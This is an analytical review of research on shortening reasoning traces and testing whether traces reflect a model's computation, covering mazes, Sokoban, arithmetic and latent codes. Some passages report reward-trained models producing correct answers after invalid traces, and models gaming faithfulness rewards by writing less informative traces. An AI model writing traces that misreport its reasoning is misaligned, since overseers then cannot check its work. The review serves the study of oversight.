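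That could be right, but the codes may also hold too little information. A written solution contains exact intermediate results, and one code chosen from 1,024 can't preserve the details of 16 tokens of algebra. The 8B model got 18.3 percent with iCoT, which deletes text without replacing it, so the codes may not be helping much. Testing smaller chunks or a larger codebook would help separate the two explanations, since either change would let the codes hold more without leaving more text as an anchor.

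The curriculum result doesn't fit the anchor explanation very well. Eight passes with 16 tokens each replace at most 128 tokens, so a typical trace would still be mostly words after the last pass. But the 8B model scored 15.8 percent, about the same as with all codes. Either the schedule replaced much more than the description implies, or a gradual schedule lowers the score for some other reason.

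Random chunks did much better than Su and colleagues' discussion suggests, at least for the largest model. The main method's 1.6-point lead with the 8B model comes entirely from the 30 Gaokao questions, of which it got nine right and random replacement five. On the other six benchmarks, random chunks average 39.7 percent and the main method 39.2. Random replacement also turns half the trace into codes, so answers that followed the same pattern would be nearly 50 percent shorter, compared with 11 percent for the main method. Su and colleagues give no answer lengths for the models trained with random replacement, which might have offered a better trade-off between accuracy and length.

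For the 3B model, the main method clearly beats random chunks, though by less than the table shows. The table lists an average of 20.5 percent for random chunks, but the individual scores average 23.4, compared with 28.7 for the main method. Su and colleagues suggest that a fixed pattern is easier to learn when the model and the data are small. The 1B results don't support this, since the gap there is under one point when recalculated the same way.

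All of these variants put real codes into the trace. None was trained with the same random *m* but with the first *m* tokens deleted or replaced with identical filler tokens. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 3 to 4.5 points comes from the codes' content and how much from training on randomly shortened openings. In the *Dualformer* experiments, randomly deleting steps had already raised one model's mathematics score without any codes.

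### Two attention maps

Su and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about why the codes help. They picked two questions at random and measured the last layer's attention to each prompt token, averaged over its heads. The first question is to find the difference between 120 percent of 30 and 130 percent of 20. In the second, Mark has $50, earns $10 a day and wants a bike that costs $300.

On both questions, the model with codes gave more attention to the numbers than the model trained on complete written traces did. On the second, it also gave more attention to words that imply an operation, such as "earns". Su and colleagues conclude that partly compressing the trace lets the model focus on the important tokens.

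Two questions are too few to support that explanation, and both models answered the first one correctly. On the second, the model with codes correctly answered 25 days. The other model subtracted to get −$250, wrote that Mark couldn't have a negative amount of money, added $50 and $300 instead, and answered 35. Its attention may have been weaker because it was already making a mistake, or the mistake may have had an unrelated cause. To test the explanation, Su and colleagues would have to compare attention over hundreds of questions, including many that both models answer correctly, and check whether changing the attention changes the answers.

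## Measuring what shorter traces cost in accuracy

The FAIR papers mostly report that shorter traces don't reduce accuracy, and often that they improve it. The reliability of these results depends on what the scores measure and how strong the models they are compared against are.

### What a best-of-64 score measures

Suppose a model finds the shortest path 5 percent of the time on every maze. The chance that all 64 answers fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4 percent, so its best-of-64 score is 96 percent. A model that is right 1 percent of the time would still score 47 percent.

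Real scores don't follow this formula, because some mazes are harder than others. A model's attempts at a given maze are independent, but it may nearly always solve one maze and nearly always fail another, so its successes cluster on the easier mazes. In the Sokoban experiments by Lehnert and colleagues, the complete-trace model gave an optimal plan in 56.3 percent of single responses. If all puzzles were equally hard, 64 attempts would almost always include an optimal plan, yet the model found one for only 90.8 percent of puzzles. The mathematics results in *Dualformer* show the same pattern. The baseline Llama-3-8B answered 19.7 percent of questions correctly with greedy decoding. Twenty independent attempts at that rate would include a correct answer about 99 percent of the time, but Su and colleagues report 62.7 percent.

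A best-of-64 score is therefore a poor measure of single-answer accuracy. A model that scores 80 percent might solve 80 percent of the mazes on every attempt and never solve the rest, or it might solve each maze on about 2.5 percent of attempts.

For mazes, best-of-64 is the accuracy a user gets by generating 64 responses and keeping the shortest plan that works. A program can easily check whether a plan works, and the shortest working plan is optimal whenever the batch contains an optimal one. The published trace lengths are for one response, though. In 30-by-30 mazes, 64 responses take about 98,000 trace tokens from the complete-trace model and 55,000 from Dualformer in slow mode.

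Mathematics usually has no such checker. When Su and colleagues made the baseline Mistral-7B answer without a trace, at least one of 20 samples was right for 29.8 percent of questions. The model got 16.9 percent right with a single written solution of 527 tokens, and 20 bare answers probably use fewer tokens than that solution. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 20 is right, and some of the correct ones may be lucky guesses at small whole numbers.

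### How accurate a single answer could be

*Dualformer* does not report single-answer scores for mazes, but its tables set limits on them. In fast mode on the largest mazes, 66 percent of the mazes had at least three optimal plans among their 64 responses, 14 percent had one or two, and 20 percent had none. The share of optimal responses was therefore between 3.3 percent (if each maze in the first group had three and each in the second had one) and 66.4 percent (if they had 64 and two). The same calculation works for the other models.

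| 30 × 30 mazes | At least one optimal plan in 64 | At least three | Possible share of single answers that are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 30.0% | 26.0% | 1.3–26.1% |
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 66.0% | 3.3–66.4% |
| Complete-trace | 93.3% | 82.4% | 4.0–82.7% |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 93.2% | 4.4–93.3% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. These scores don't even establish that fast mode beats the solution-only model on a single try, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

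If any working plan counts as correct, the number of different correct plans slightly narrows the possible range for the share of correct responses. Fast mode found an average of 18.23 different working plans per maze, so at least 28 percent of its responses must have reached the goal. The solution-only model's share could be anywhere from 3 to 48 percent.

Su and colleagues had all 64 responses when they computed these scores, so they could have calculated the average success rate without generating more. Their released code should let an outside group train the models and measure that rate.

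### Two definitions of success weighted by cost

*Dualformer* was supposed to grade every response by success weighted by cost (SWC). If the shortest path through a maze is 30 steps, a 40-step plan scores 30/40, or 0.75, and a failed plan scores zero.

Both A* papers use the name, but they define it differently. Lehnert and colleagues take the best working plan among the 64 responses to each task:

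SWC = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · l*ᵢ / max(lᵢ, l*ᵢ), summed over the n tasks

Here cᵢ is 1 if any response to task i worked and 0 otherwise, lᵢ is the cost of the best plan, and l*ᵢ is the optimal cost. Su and colleagues instead define the score for a task as the mean over all 64 responses.

The two definitions can give very different scores. If a model produces one 30-step plan for that maze, one 40-step plan and 62 failures, it scores 1 by the first definition and (1 + 0.75)/64, or about 0.03, by the second.

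This difference probably explains how fast mode scores 0.906 on the largest mazes, where a mean over all responses can't exceed about 0.86. Fast mode's scores on the other four tasks are also too high to be means over all responses. If SWC uses only the best plan, all four maze scores are possible, and so is the Sokoban score if its optimal and solved percentages were swapped.

Sokoban provides a second check. Fewer than 60 percent of the complete-trace model's responses in the original test ended in a working plan, so a mean over all responses should be below 0.6. Su and colleagues report 0.944 for the same kind of model, close to the 0.924 that Lehnert and colleagues got by scoring only the best plan. The most likely explanation is that Su and colleagues reused the earlier scoring code and described it wrongly.

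A few scores don't fit either definition. Auto mode has an SWC of 0.989 on the largest mazes, but it solved only 98.4 percent of them. No version of the score can exceed the share of tasks solved. The solution-only model's score on 15-by-15 mazes is 0.610 in the main results and 0.80 in the appendix.

So readers can't tell from the SWC scores, or from anything else in the paper, how often a single fast-mode answer is right.

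### The gain from codes on better training data

*Token Assorted* avoids this problem because its mathematics scores come from single greedy answers. The weak point of these scores is the baseline. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama model on MetaMathQA, codes raised its average from 33.4 to 37.9 percent. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with DART-MATH, a collection that focuses on difficult questions.

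| Benchmark | Complete written trace | Codes, then words | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.1% | 43.2% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 83.9% | 10% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 30.7% | 33.3% | 27% |
| DeepMind-Math | 47.8% | 44.7% | 23% |
| College-Math | 45.7% | 47.1% | 19% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.1% | 13.3% | 10% |
| TheoremQA | 21.2% | 20.3% | 9% |
| Average | 40.4% | 40.8% | 14% |

The average gain shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.4. That 0.4 comes from the 30 Gaokao questions, and without them both models average 42.1 percent. When all the questions are pooled, the model with codes gets about 20 more right out of roughly 11,600, a difference that chance could easily explain.

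Switching the training data from MetaMathQA to DART-MATH raised the written-trace model's score by 7 points, more than adding the codes did. The written-trace model trained on DART-MATH also beats the model with codes trained on MetaMathQA. The codes may have been making up for something MetaMathQA lacks, such as variety or difficulty, that DART-MATH provides.

The token saving holds up better. Su and colleagues report it as 16 percent, but their averages of 529.1 and 452.7 tokens give 14.4 percent. Excluding the Gaokao questions again lowers it to 12 percent. Equal accuracy with about an eighth fewer tokens is a useful result, but more modest than the one claimed in the abstract.

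The 8B model's 13.3-point gain on the Gaokao questions with MetaMathQA was only four more correct answers. In the case most favourable to the codes, the model with the codes solved the same five questions as the model without them, plus four more. Even then, the difference is weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The 3B model gained two correct answers and the 1B model gained none.

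One of the competing methods, pause tokens, may not have been tested on the same Gaokao questions as the others. Its three models scored 2.0, 4.1 and 6.1 percent, which is impossible with 30 questions and one answer to each. The scores match one, two and three right answers out of 49. The 30.7 percent in the DART-MATH results is also impossible with 30 questions, but it is probably a misprint for 30.0.

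### What a fair comparison holds equal

A researcher can credit a gain to shorter traces only if both models get about the same training compute, the same number of attempts and the same number of tokens for answers, and the baseline gets as much tuning as the new method. None of the papers meets all four conditions.

| | Searchformer | Dualformer | Token Assorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same steps, but models with traces process far more tokens | Slightly less than the complete-trace model, much more than the solution-only model | One pass for each main mathematics model, plus the VQ-VAE; unequal in logic |
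| Attempts per task | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Tokens at inference | Unequal | Equal only for fast mode against solution-only | Unequal, in the baseline's favour |
| Tuning | One learning rate per model size | Three sets of dropping probabilities tried; baselines keep earlier settings | One learning rate per model size, with no separate search reported for baselines |

Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts can be unfair when one writes much more than the other. If a maze plan takes about 100 tokens, 64 slow-mode responses on the largest mazes use as many tokens as 37 from the complete-trace model, so slow mode's lead would probably grow if both models had the same token budget. The complete-trace model could make about four attempts with the tokens fast mode uses for 64 plans, and the published scores don't show whether it would beat fast mode's 80 percent with those four.

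This comparison matters more to a user than the one between fast mode and the solution-only model. A user with a fixed budget could use either model, and has to choose between many quick answers and a few long ones.

Tuning affects the smaller gains most. In the trace-dropping experiments on mathematics, the headline gain of 1.7 points for Mistral-7B is the best result from four dropping rates compared on the test questions. The average gain over the four rates is 0.9 points. Su and colleagues report all four results, but a proper test would first choose the rate on separate questions.

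Random variation between training runs is another problem. Lehnert and colleagues generally trained each model five times and averaged the results. Their standard error of 1.6 points for the complete-trace model in Sokoban implies that a single run typically lands three or four points from the average. *Dualformer* gives one figure per model and no margins of error. Its slow mode beats the complete-trace model in Sokoban by 1.6 points, which could easily come from one lucky run. Variation of that size couldn't explain fast mode's 50-point lead over the solution-only model on large mazes.

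*Dualformer* re-measured the accuracy of the complete-trace and bootstrapped models on Sokoban, and its scores were within about two points of the original ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new scores come from the same lab, with several of the same researchers and the same scoring method.

### Models with much longer traces

The mathematics models in these papers write answers of about 500 to 650 tokens. Recent reasoning models write far more. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 11,394 tokens on the AIME 2024 competition. Such models usually learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning, where a program scores sampled responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

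A common way to shorten these traces is a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the score for every token, so the shorter of two correct responses scores higher. Bootstrapping similarly favors shorter correct responses, but it discards failed ones. A length penalty can apply to failed responses too, so it can also shorten long, unsuccessful searches.

How much accuracy is at risk depends on the size of the length penalty. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens. The deduction for a 6,000-token trace is 0.6 points, so the trace is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 60 percentage points. On a hard question, where the trace might raise that chance from 10 to 50 percent, the model would have a higher expected score if it guessed. A penalty that works well on easy questions can therefore lower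 accuracy on hard ones, and an average over mostly easy questions would hide the loss.

Another option is to set a token limit for part of the task. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to give a quick answer within a strict budget, check it, think longer if necessary, and then summarize the longer solution. The paper reported that average accuracy rose from 25.6 to 27.3 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 45.9 to 51.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B. The first model's quick answers alone scored 25.2 percent, using fewer than 1,000 tokens. That is only 2.1 points below its score with the full process, which fits Dualformer's finding that one model can learn to answer both quickly and at length. But these models have only 1.5 billion parameters, and the first one gets about three quarters of the questions wrong in either mode. Extra thinking may help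 a stronger model much more, as Qwen3-8B's large drop on AIME 2024 with reasoning off suggests.

FAIR tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, and the A* models are all below 1 billion. Su and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether trace dropping helps as models get larger.

Trace length is probably a bigger obstacle than model size. Token Assorted replaces at most 256 tokens with 16 codes, which would shorten an 11,394-token trace by about 2 percent. Saving more would require a much higher limit, but the method performed poorly in the paper's own tests with traces made entirely of codes. Trace dropping requires a trace that divides into separate steps, which is easy for a numbered solution but harder for a trace with digressions, backtracking and corrections.

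Bootstrapping would be the easiest to carry over, since it needs only a way to check the final answer. But it would take a lot of compute, because 32 samples of that length come to about 365,000 tokens, and each round would need 32 samples for every question in the training set.

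## Checking whether a readable trace reports what the model did

Shortening a trace hides what the model did only if the full trace showed it. A complete A* log seems like the best kind of trace for checking a model's work, because every clause refers to a square in the maze and A*'s rules limit what can come next. But the FAIR papers mostly scored the plans and left open whether the logs were valid or whether the models used them. Karthik Valmeekam, Vardhan Palod, Kaya Stechly, Atharva Gundawar and Subbarao Kambhampati, all at Arizona State University, studied both questions in *Beyond Semantics*, which they released in May 2025 and revised in 2026.

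### Replaying the log

They kept Searchformer's maze format and trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. One model learned from Searchformer-style mazes, with walls placed at random, and another from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which carves corridors so that exactly one path connects any two squares.

Their validator reads a log clause by clause and keeps its own frontier and closed set. It fails the whole log at the first error. These are the types of error that the 2026 version counts, with examples from the three-by-three maze:

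| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | "create 0 1 c1", with no estimate |
| Wall exploration | Creating (1,2), which is a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | Creating (1,0) right after closing (0,1), which only touches it diagonally |
| Not in the frontier | Closing (1,1) before creating it |
| Already closed | Closing (0,1) a second time |
| Goal not reached | Ending the log without closing (1,0) |
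| Trace-plan mismatch | Reaching the goal through (0,0) in the log but through (1,1) in the plan |

The plan in the last example is a correct shortest path, but the log doesn't lead to it.

The 2025 version had one more error category, for closing a square while another in the frontier had a lower sum of cost and estimate. The 2026 counts omit this category and still add up to 100 percent. Either the models never made this error before any other, or the validator no longer checks for it. Dropping the check would be a real loss, because taking the lowest sum is the rule that makes a search A*.

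### Valid logs among the correct plans

On mazes like those in training, 97.7 percent of the Wilson model's correct plans followed a valid log, compared with 81.1 percent for the Searchformer-style model. The share fell to 51.8 percent on the hardest Wilson problems.

These tests are strict because one bad clause fails the whole log. A log for a 30-by-30 Searchformer-style maze has about 300 clauses, going by the average length in the *Dualformer* tables. If errors were independent, a pass rate of 81.1 percent would mean about one bad clause in 1,500. An invalid log may be almost entirely right or it may be nonsense, and we can't tell which from the pass rate.

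Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the Searchformer-style model on four kinds of maze it had not trained on. Among these, Kruskal mazes have many short dead ends, depth-first mazes have long corridors, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves. The last column shows results for a model trained on logs of the wrong mazes.

| Test mazes | Correct logs: plans right | Valid logs among those | Swapped logs: plans right |
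|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |

For this model, valid logs and correct plans seem fairly tightly linked in Valmeekam and colleagues' own tables, although they describe the link as loose. Averaged over the five kinds of maze, 39.7 percent of responses had a valid log, 44.7 percent had a correct plan, and 38.7 percent had both. So nearly every response with a valid log had a correct plan, compared with about one in ten of the others.

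This is partly automatic, because the validator also fails any log that doesn't match its plan. But even if every mismatch is counted as a valid log, the rates are still at least 83 percent and at most 11 percent, respectively. A reader with no other way to judge the plan would learn a lot from replaying the log.

The mismatches still give reason to doubt that the model always used its log. In 6.7 percent of responses, the model ran a legal search to the goal and then wrote a plan that the search didn't support.

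The exact validity figures should be treated with some caution. Those printed for a second training run, with different initial weights, are probably shares of all responses, not of correct plans. They are just below that run's plan accuracy on all five kinds of maze. On Searchformer-style mazes, for example, validity is 58.9 percent and accuracy is 64.9 percent, and on Wilson mazes they are 42.6 and 43.3 percent. If so, dividing validity by accuracy gives the validity among correct plans, which is 91 to 98 percent and higher than in the first run on every kind of maze.

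Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their validator on models with 15 to 175 million parameters that Lehnert and colleagues had trained. They report "a significant number" of correct plans after invalid logs at every size. Fewer than 1 percent of the logs in the original training data had errors, so the models can't have learned many of their mistakes from that data. This result and the earlier one, in which such models reproduced more than 90 percent of logs token for token, can both hold because the earlier models had learned from A* with fixed tie-breaking, which makes the next clause much easier to predict.

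### Logs from the wrong maze

In the swap experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the A* logs among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct plan but was paired with another maze's log. A model trained this way writes a well-formed log that doesn't match the maze it was given, and often begins by exploring from the wrong square or moving into a wall. None of its logs were valid, but it found a correct plan in 89.1 percent of Searchformer-style mazes, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on correct logs.

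Repeat runs gave similar results. With new initial weights, the scores were 86.8 and 64.9 percent. With a different shuffle of the logs, the swapped model scored 86.4 percent.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from this that a log helps for some reason other than its meaning. They suggest that it acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it.

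The experiment shows that a model can benefit from logs unrelated to its maze. I don't think it shows that correct logs help for the same reason, and the comparison between the two models has some problems.

A score of 56.2 percent looks low for a model with 380 million parameters trained on half a million mazes. Nolte and colleagues reported 70.2 percent for a model less than half that size trained on a fifth of the data. The error counts suggest that malformed responses lowered the score. Across all five kinds of maze, 31.1 percent of the responses from the model with correct logs contained a clause that didn't parse, compared with 4.5 percent for the swapped model. That 27-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap in average accuracy. Writing a correct log is hard, and a model that loses track of the search may never produce a usable plan. The swapped model's task is easier because its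 logs only need to be plausible.

The amount of training data also matters. In the 2025 version, the result reversed with only 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes, where models trained on correct logs scored 47.0 percent and those trained on swapped logs scored 23.4 percent. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, the two were about equal, at 50.1 and 51.6 percent, while a model trained only on solutions scored 4.0 percent.

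In Sokoban, neither kind of log helped. On puzzles harder than average, the solution-only model solved 18.1 percent, the model with correct logs 1.1 percent and the swapped model 2.3 percent. Both models trained with logs failed nearly every puzzle, so comparing them reveals little about which kind of log is better, although Valmeekam and colleagues count the result as support for their view.

The most important exception comes from Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written out as English sentences.

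| Test mazes | Solution-only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Here the correct logs beat the swapped ones on every kind of maze, and on the first three kinds every correct plan came after a valid log. Fine-tuning on swapped logs and fine-tuning on plans alone both brought the model far above its starting point of 1.3 percent on Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues stress the gain from swapped logs, but those logs were slightly worse than no log on the first three kinds of maze and much worse on the fourth. The researchers suspect Qwen had already seen maze problems and only needed to learn the format of the answer.

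### Rewarding only the plan

Most current reasoning models go through reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer regardless of the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way too, sampling 16 responses for each task and using a method called GRPO to compare them with one another.

The Searchformer-style model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, exactly the swapped model's score before any reinforcement learning. Among its correct plans, the share with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The whole improvement came from correct plans with logs that broke the rules, which rose from about 11 to 50 percent of all mazes, while correct plans with valid logs fell from about 46 to 39 percent.

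Across all the test mazes, parsing errors fell from 31.1 to 21.7 percent of responses, so the model didn't just become sloppier about notation. Logs whose first error was closing a square not in the frontier rose from 18.0 to 40.2 percent. A model that had learned to leave out create clauses would be expected to produce this pattern, though the counts don't show which clauses were missing. Bootstrapping could have rewarded this kind of omission in Searchformer.

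Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. For the Wilson model, the share of logs without errors rose slightly, from 42.6 to 47.8 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped logs. When a quarter of the logs were swapped, validity on Wilson mazes rose from 84.9 to 91.9 percent during reinforcement learning. With three quarters swapped, it fell from 30.3 to 13.2 percent, while accuracy rose from 60.0 to 91.2 percent. Apparently, validity can rise or fall when the reward is for the plan, depending partly on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

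### Long logs for easy mazes

The length of a trace is not a reliable measure of effort. Trace length followed problem difficulty to some extent on mazes like those in the models' training data, but this relationship did not hold outside the training distribution.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe an extreme case, a grid with no walls between the start and the goal. A* needs very little searching here if it breaks ties well, but the models often wrote extremely long logs and in many cases ran out of space before finishing.

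Bad tie-breaking doesn't seem enough to explain the failure. In an open grid, every square in the rectangle between start and goal has the same sum of cost and estimate, so a search that breaks ties badly can visit many of them. But creating and closing all 900 squares of a 30-by-30 grid once takes only 9,000 tokens, and the 2025 models had room for 32,000. Dualformer also failed on mazes with few walls, so models of this kind seem to handle open space badly in general.

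This also affects how to read the main results on shorter traces, because a trace's length doesn't show how hard the problem was for the model or how carefully the model searched.

### Reading traces as thoughts

At ICML in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues drew on these results to argue that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". Current training rewards correct answers, so the text doesn't have to be a sound derivation. Because models learn from human writing, they produce text that sounds like someone working on a problem. That style may lead readers to trust the answer more than they should.

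Some evidence supports that last step. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a user study by members of their group in which people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. In another of the group's studies, DeepSeek R1's long, meandering traces were the best training material for smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

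Their position is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that a trace can have an interpretable meaning, but they deny that it must have one or that a user can rely on it. They make an exception for messages that a model sends to other software, which have to mean something outside the model. They recommend checking the answer itself to decide whether to trust it.

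That advice works well for mazes but helps less with questions whose answers nobody can check, which is where a reader would most want a trustworthy trace.

Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also accepted that the evidence from small models may not carry over to the largest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was blunter in dismissing critical papers from 2025, but his specific complaint was about results from Apple, not the maze experiments. He said anyone could read the chain of thought that OpenAI had released for its solution to a famous geometry problem, but that release was a rewritten summary, and outsiders can't run a validator on a summary.

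### Arithmetic problems with a checker

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, moves from mazes to word problems. It uses iGSM, a collection of artificial grade-school math problems. Each problem comes with a complete record of which quantities depend on which others, so a program can check every step of a written solution.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested on problems of up to 23. At 15 operations, 0.5 percent of the correct answers had an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers.

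Nearly half of those 750 traces failed to parse. Most of the rest had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in some step, which a reader would notice only by going back to the problem. The checker fails a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value happens to be right.

Puduppully and colleagues also repeated the swap experiment, and this time swapped traces didn't help at all.

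| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The swapped model's average of 81.7 percent comes from short problems. It correctly answers nearly every problem of up to four operations, which a model can evidently solve without writing anything useful. On long problems, it does barely better than always answering zero, which is right about 15 percent of the time.

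The results may differ from those on mazes because the two tasks need different kinds of computation. In iGSM, each quantity depends on earlier ones, so the model benefits from writing down intermediate results. Finding a path allows more work in parallel, and Nolte and colleagues showed that a small network can find most paths without a log. In mazes, a few hundred irrelevant tokens may therefore still help by giving the model extra passes through its layers, much like filler tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation on the swapped maze models.

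The shuffled traces don't strongly support the view that meaning is irrelevant, even though none of them passes the checker. The shuffled block still contains the right names and values, though in the wrong order, and the sentences after it are intact. The model loses a little information and keeps most of its accuracy, then loses more of both as the shuffling increases.

Models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities that the question needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that computed everything, the models computed nearly everything too. They also asked the ordinary model about a quantity in the middle of a problem instead of the last one. At 20 operations, this raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4 to only 3.7 percent, and most of those steps led toward the quantity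 in the original question.

### Changing the trace of a finished model

Swapping logs in the training data produces a different model, so it can't show whether a model trained on correct logs depends on the logs it writes. Other researchers have instead altered the traces of already-trained models.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares two ways of testing whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, using Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One edits a written step. The other leaves the text alone and replaces the model's internal activations at that step with those for a different fact. Each change implies a specific new answer. The paper reports that the model gave this new answer for 76.9 percent of steps when the activations were replaced, compared with 11.3 percent for changes at random positions. When the text was edited, it did so for 88.2 percent.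 Most steps therefore affected the answer in both tests, but editing the text, the easier test, overstates how much the model relies on what it wrote.

The result was nearly the opposite in chemistry. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) describes tests on models that discuss a molecule's functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how it reacts. Corrupting a claim about these groups in the trace changed 1 to 11 percent of answers, while corrupting the same kind of information in the question changed 16 to 78 percent. The models seem to have taken these facts mainly from the question rather than from the trace, though other parts of the trace may have mattered more.

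Another approach is to cut the trace short and force an answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a score:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

Here T is the length of the trace in tokens, pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.5 halfway through and 0.9 at the end, the halfway point contributes about 0.15 bits. A score of zero means that cutting the trace never affects the answer.

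A low score can mean that the model settled on an answer early and kept writing. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in some open reasoning models' answers to math questions had minimal causal impact, according to Quanta Magazine. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that this depends on the task. The late steps are padding on tasks where the model settles on an answer early, but cutting them removes real computation on tasks where it is still working the answer out.

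A high score is also ambiguous, because cutting a trace removes information as well as steps. *CRoS* (2026) shows that models trained with such scores as a reward can raise them by writing less informative traces and guessing more, since a guess changes easily wherever the trace is cut. Their traces also tend to get shorter. When the reward comes from inserting errors and seeing whether the answer changes, models explore and correct themselves less. So a short trace can score well on such a test even if the model doesn't rely on it to reason.

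### What a reader can still check after each drop

The validator needs a complete log, but Dualformer was trained on logs with parts removed. The table shows how the validator's checks apply to each level of dropping.

| Trace | What a program can still check | What it can no longer check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every rule of A*, the costs, and whether the plan follows from the log | – |
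| Level 1: no close clauses | No square is a wall; each new square has an earlier neighbour with a cost one lower; the estimates are right; the search found the goal | Which square A* explored next, and whether it was in the frontier, already closed or the one with the lowest sum |
| Level 2: no costs either | No square is a wall; each new square has an earlier neighbour; the search found the goal | The model's cost calculations as well |
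| Level 3: some squares missing | No square in the log is a wall | Whether each square had a legal predecessor, and whether the search found the goal |
| Level 4: no trace | Nothing about the search | Everything about the search |

In the small maze, the log has create clauses for (0,0) and (1,1), both with cost 2, and then one for the goal, with cost 3. The goal touches both squares, so once Level 1 drops the close clauses, a reader can't tell which one the search went through.

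A more elaborate program could use the maze in the prompt to look for a legal A* run that would leave the same create clauses. This could still catch many bad logs at Levels 1 and 2, but a match would show only that such a run exists, and there may be several. At Level 3, almost any gap could be due to the missing squares.

At Levels 1 and 2, every clause left in a Dualformer trace is still a true statement about the search, so Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that dropping parts of the logs destroys their meaning seems too strong. It is closer to the truth for Level 3. Dualformer's traces also aren't labeled with the level they imitate, so if a square is missing, a reader can't know whether the model left it out as it was trained to or made a mistake.

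At every level, a program can check the plan by following it through the maze, and can run A* to see whether it is as short as possible. A reader who only wants a good path therefore loses nothing when the log gets shorter. In written mathematics, however, often the only way to check an answer is to follow the steps that led to it.

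## Reading latent codes back into words

A reader can't check a solution step by step if its first steps are numbered codes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque latent tokens may raise safety concerns, but argue that their VQ-VAE's decoder mitigates these concerns because it can turn the codes back into readable text.

The decoder always produces some text, but that text is an accurate account of the model's reasoning only if each code preserves enough of the original wording and the model uses its codes the same way the decoder translates them.

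### How much one code can hold

In the mathematics experiments, each code is one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) options, so it carries at most 10 bits of information. It stands for 16 text tokens, which leaves at most 0.625 bits per token.

The codes carry so little information that the decoder can rebuild a chunk exactly only if the question already makes most of the text predictable. Without the code, it would have to give the correct next token a probability of about 65 percent on average (2^−0.625). A large language model that reads the whole question may well manage this for a routine solution, but this decoder has only two layers and receives the question as a single vector.

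Opening phrases should be the easiest to recover. On the question about Mark's bike, the model writes code 123 and continues with "need to calculate how much more money he needs". The model trained on written traces opens with "To find out how many days Mark needs to save his money, we". That phrase is about 14 tokens long, so code 123 probably stands for something similar, and a reader loses almost nothing when the code replaces the words.

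Calculations are harder. A written trace that calculates 120 percent of 30 has to include the result, 36, which isn't in the question. If the decoder can't predict a two-digit result, that number alone takes up six or seven of the code's 10 bits. The decoder could instead work out 36 from the question, but then the text would show the decoder's arithmetic rather than the model's.

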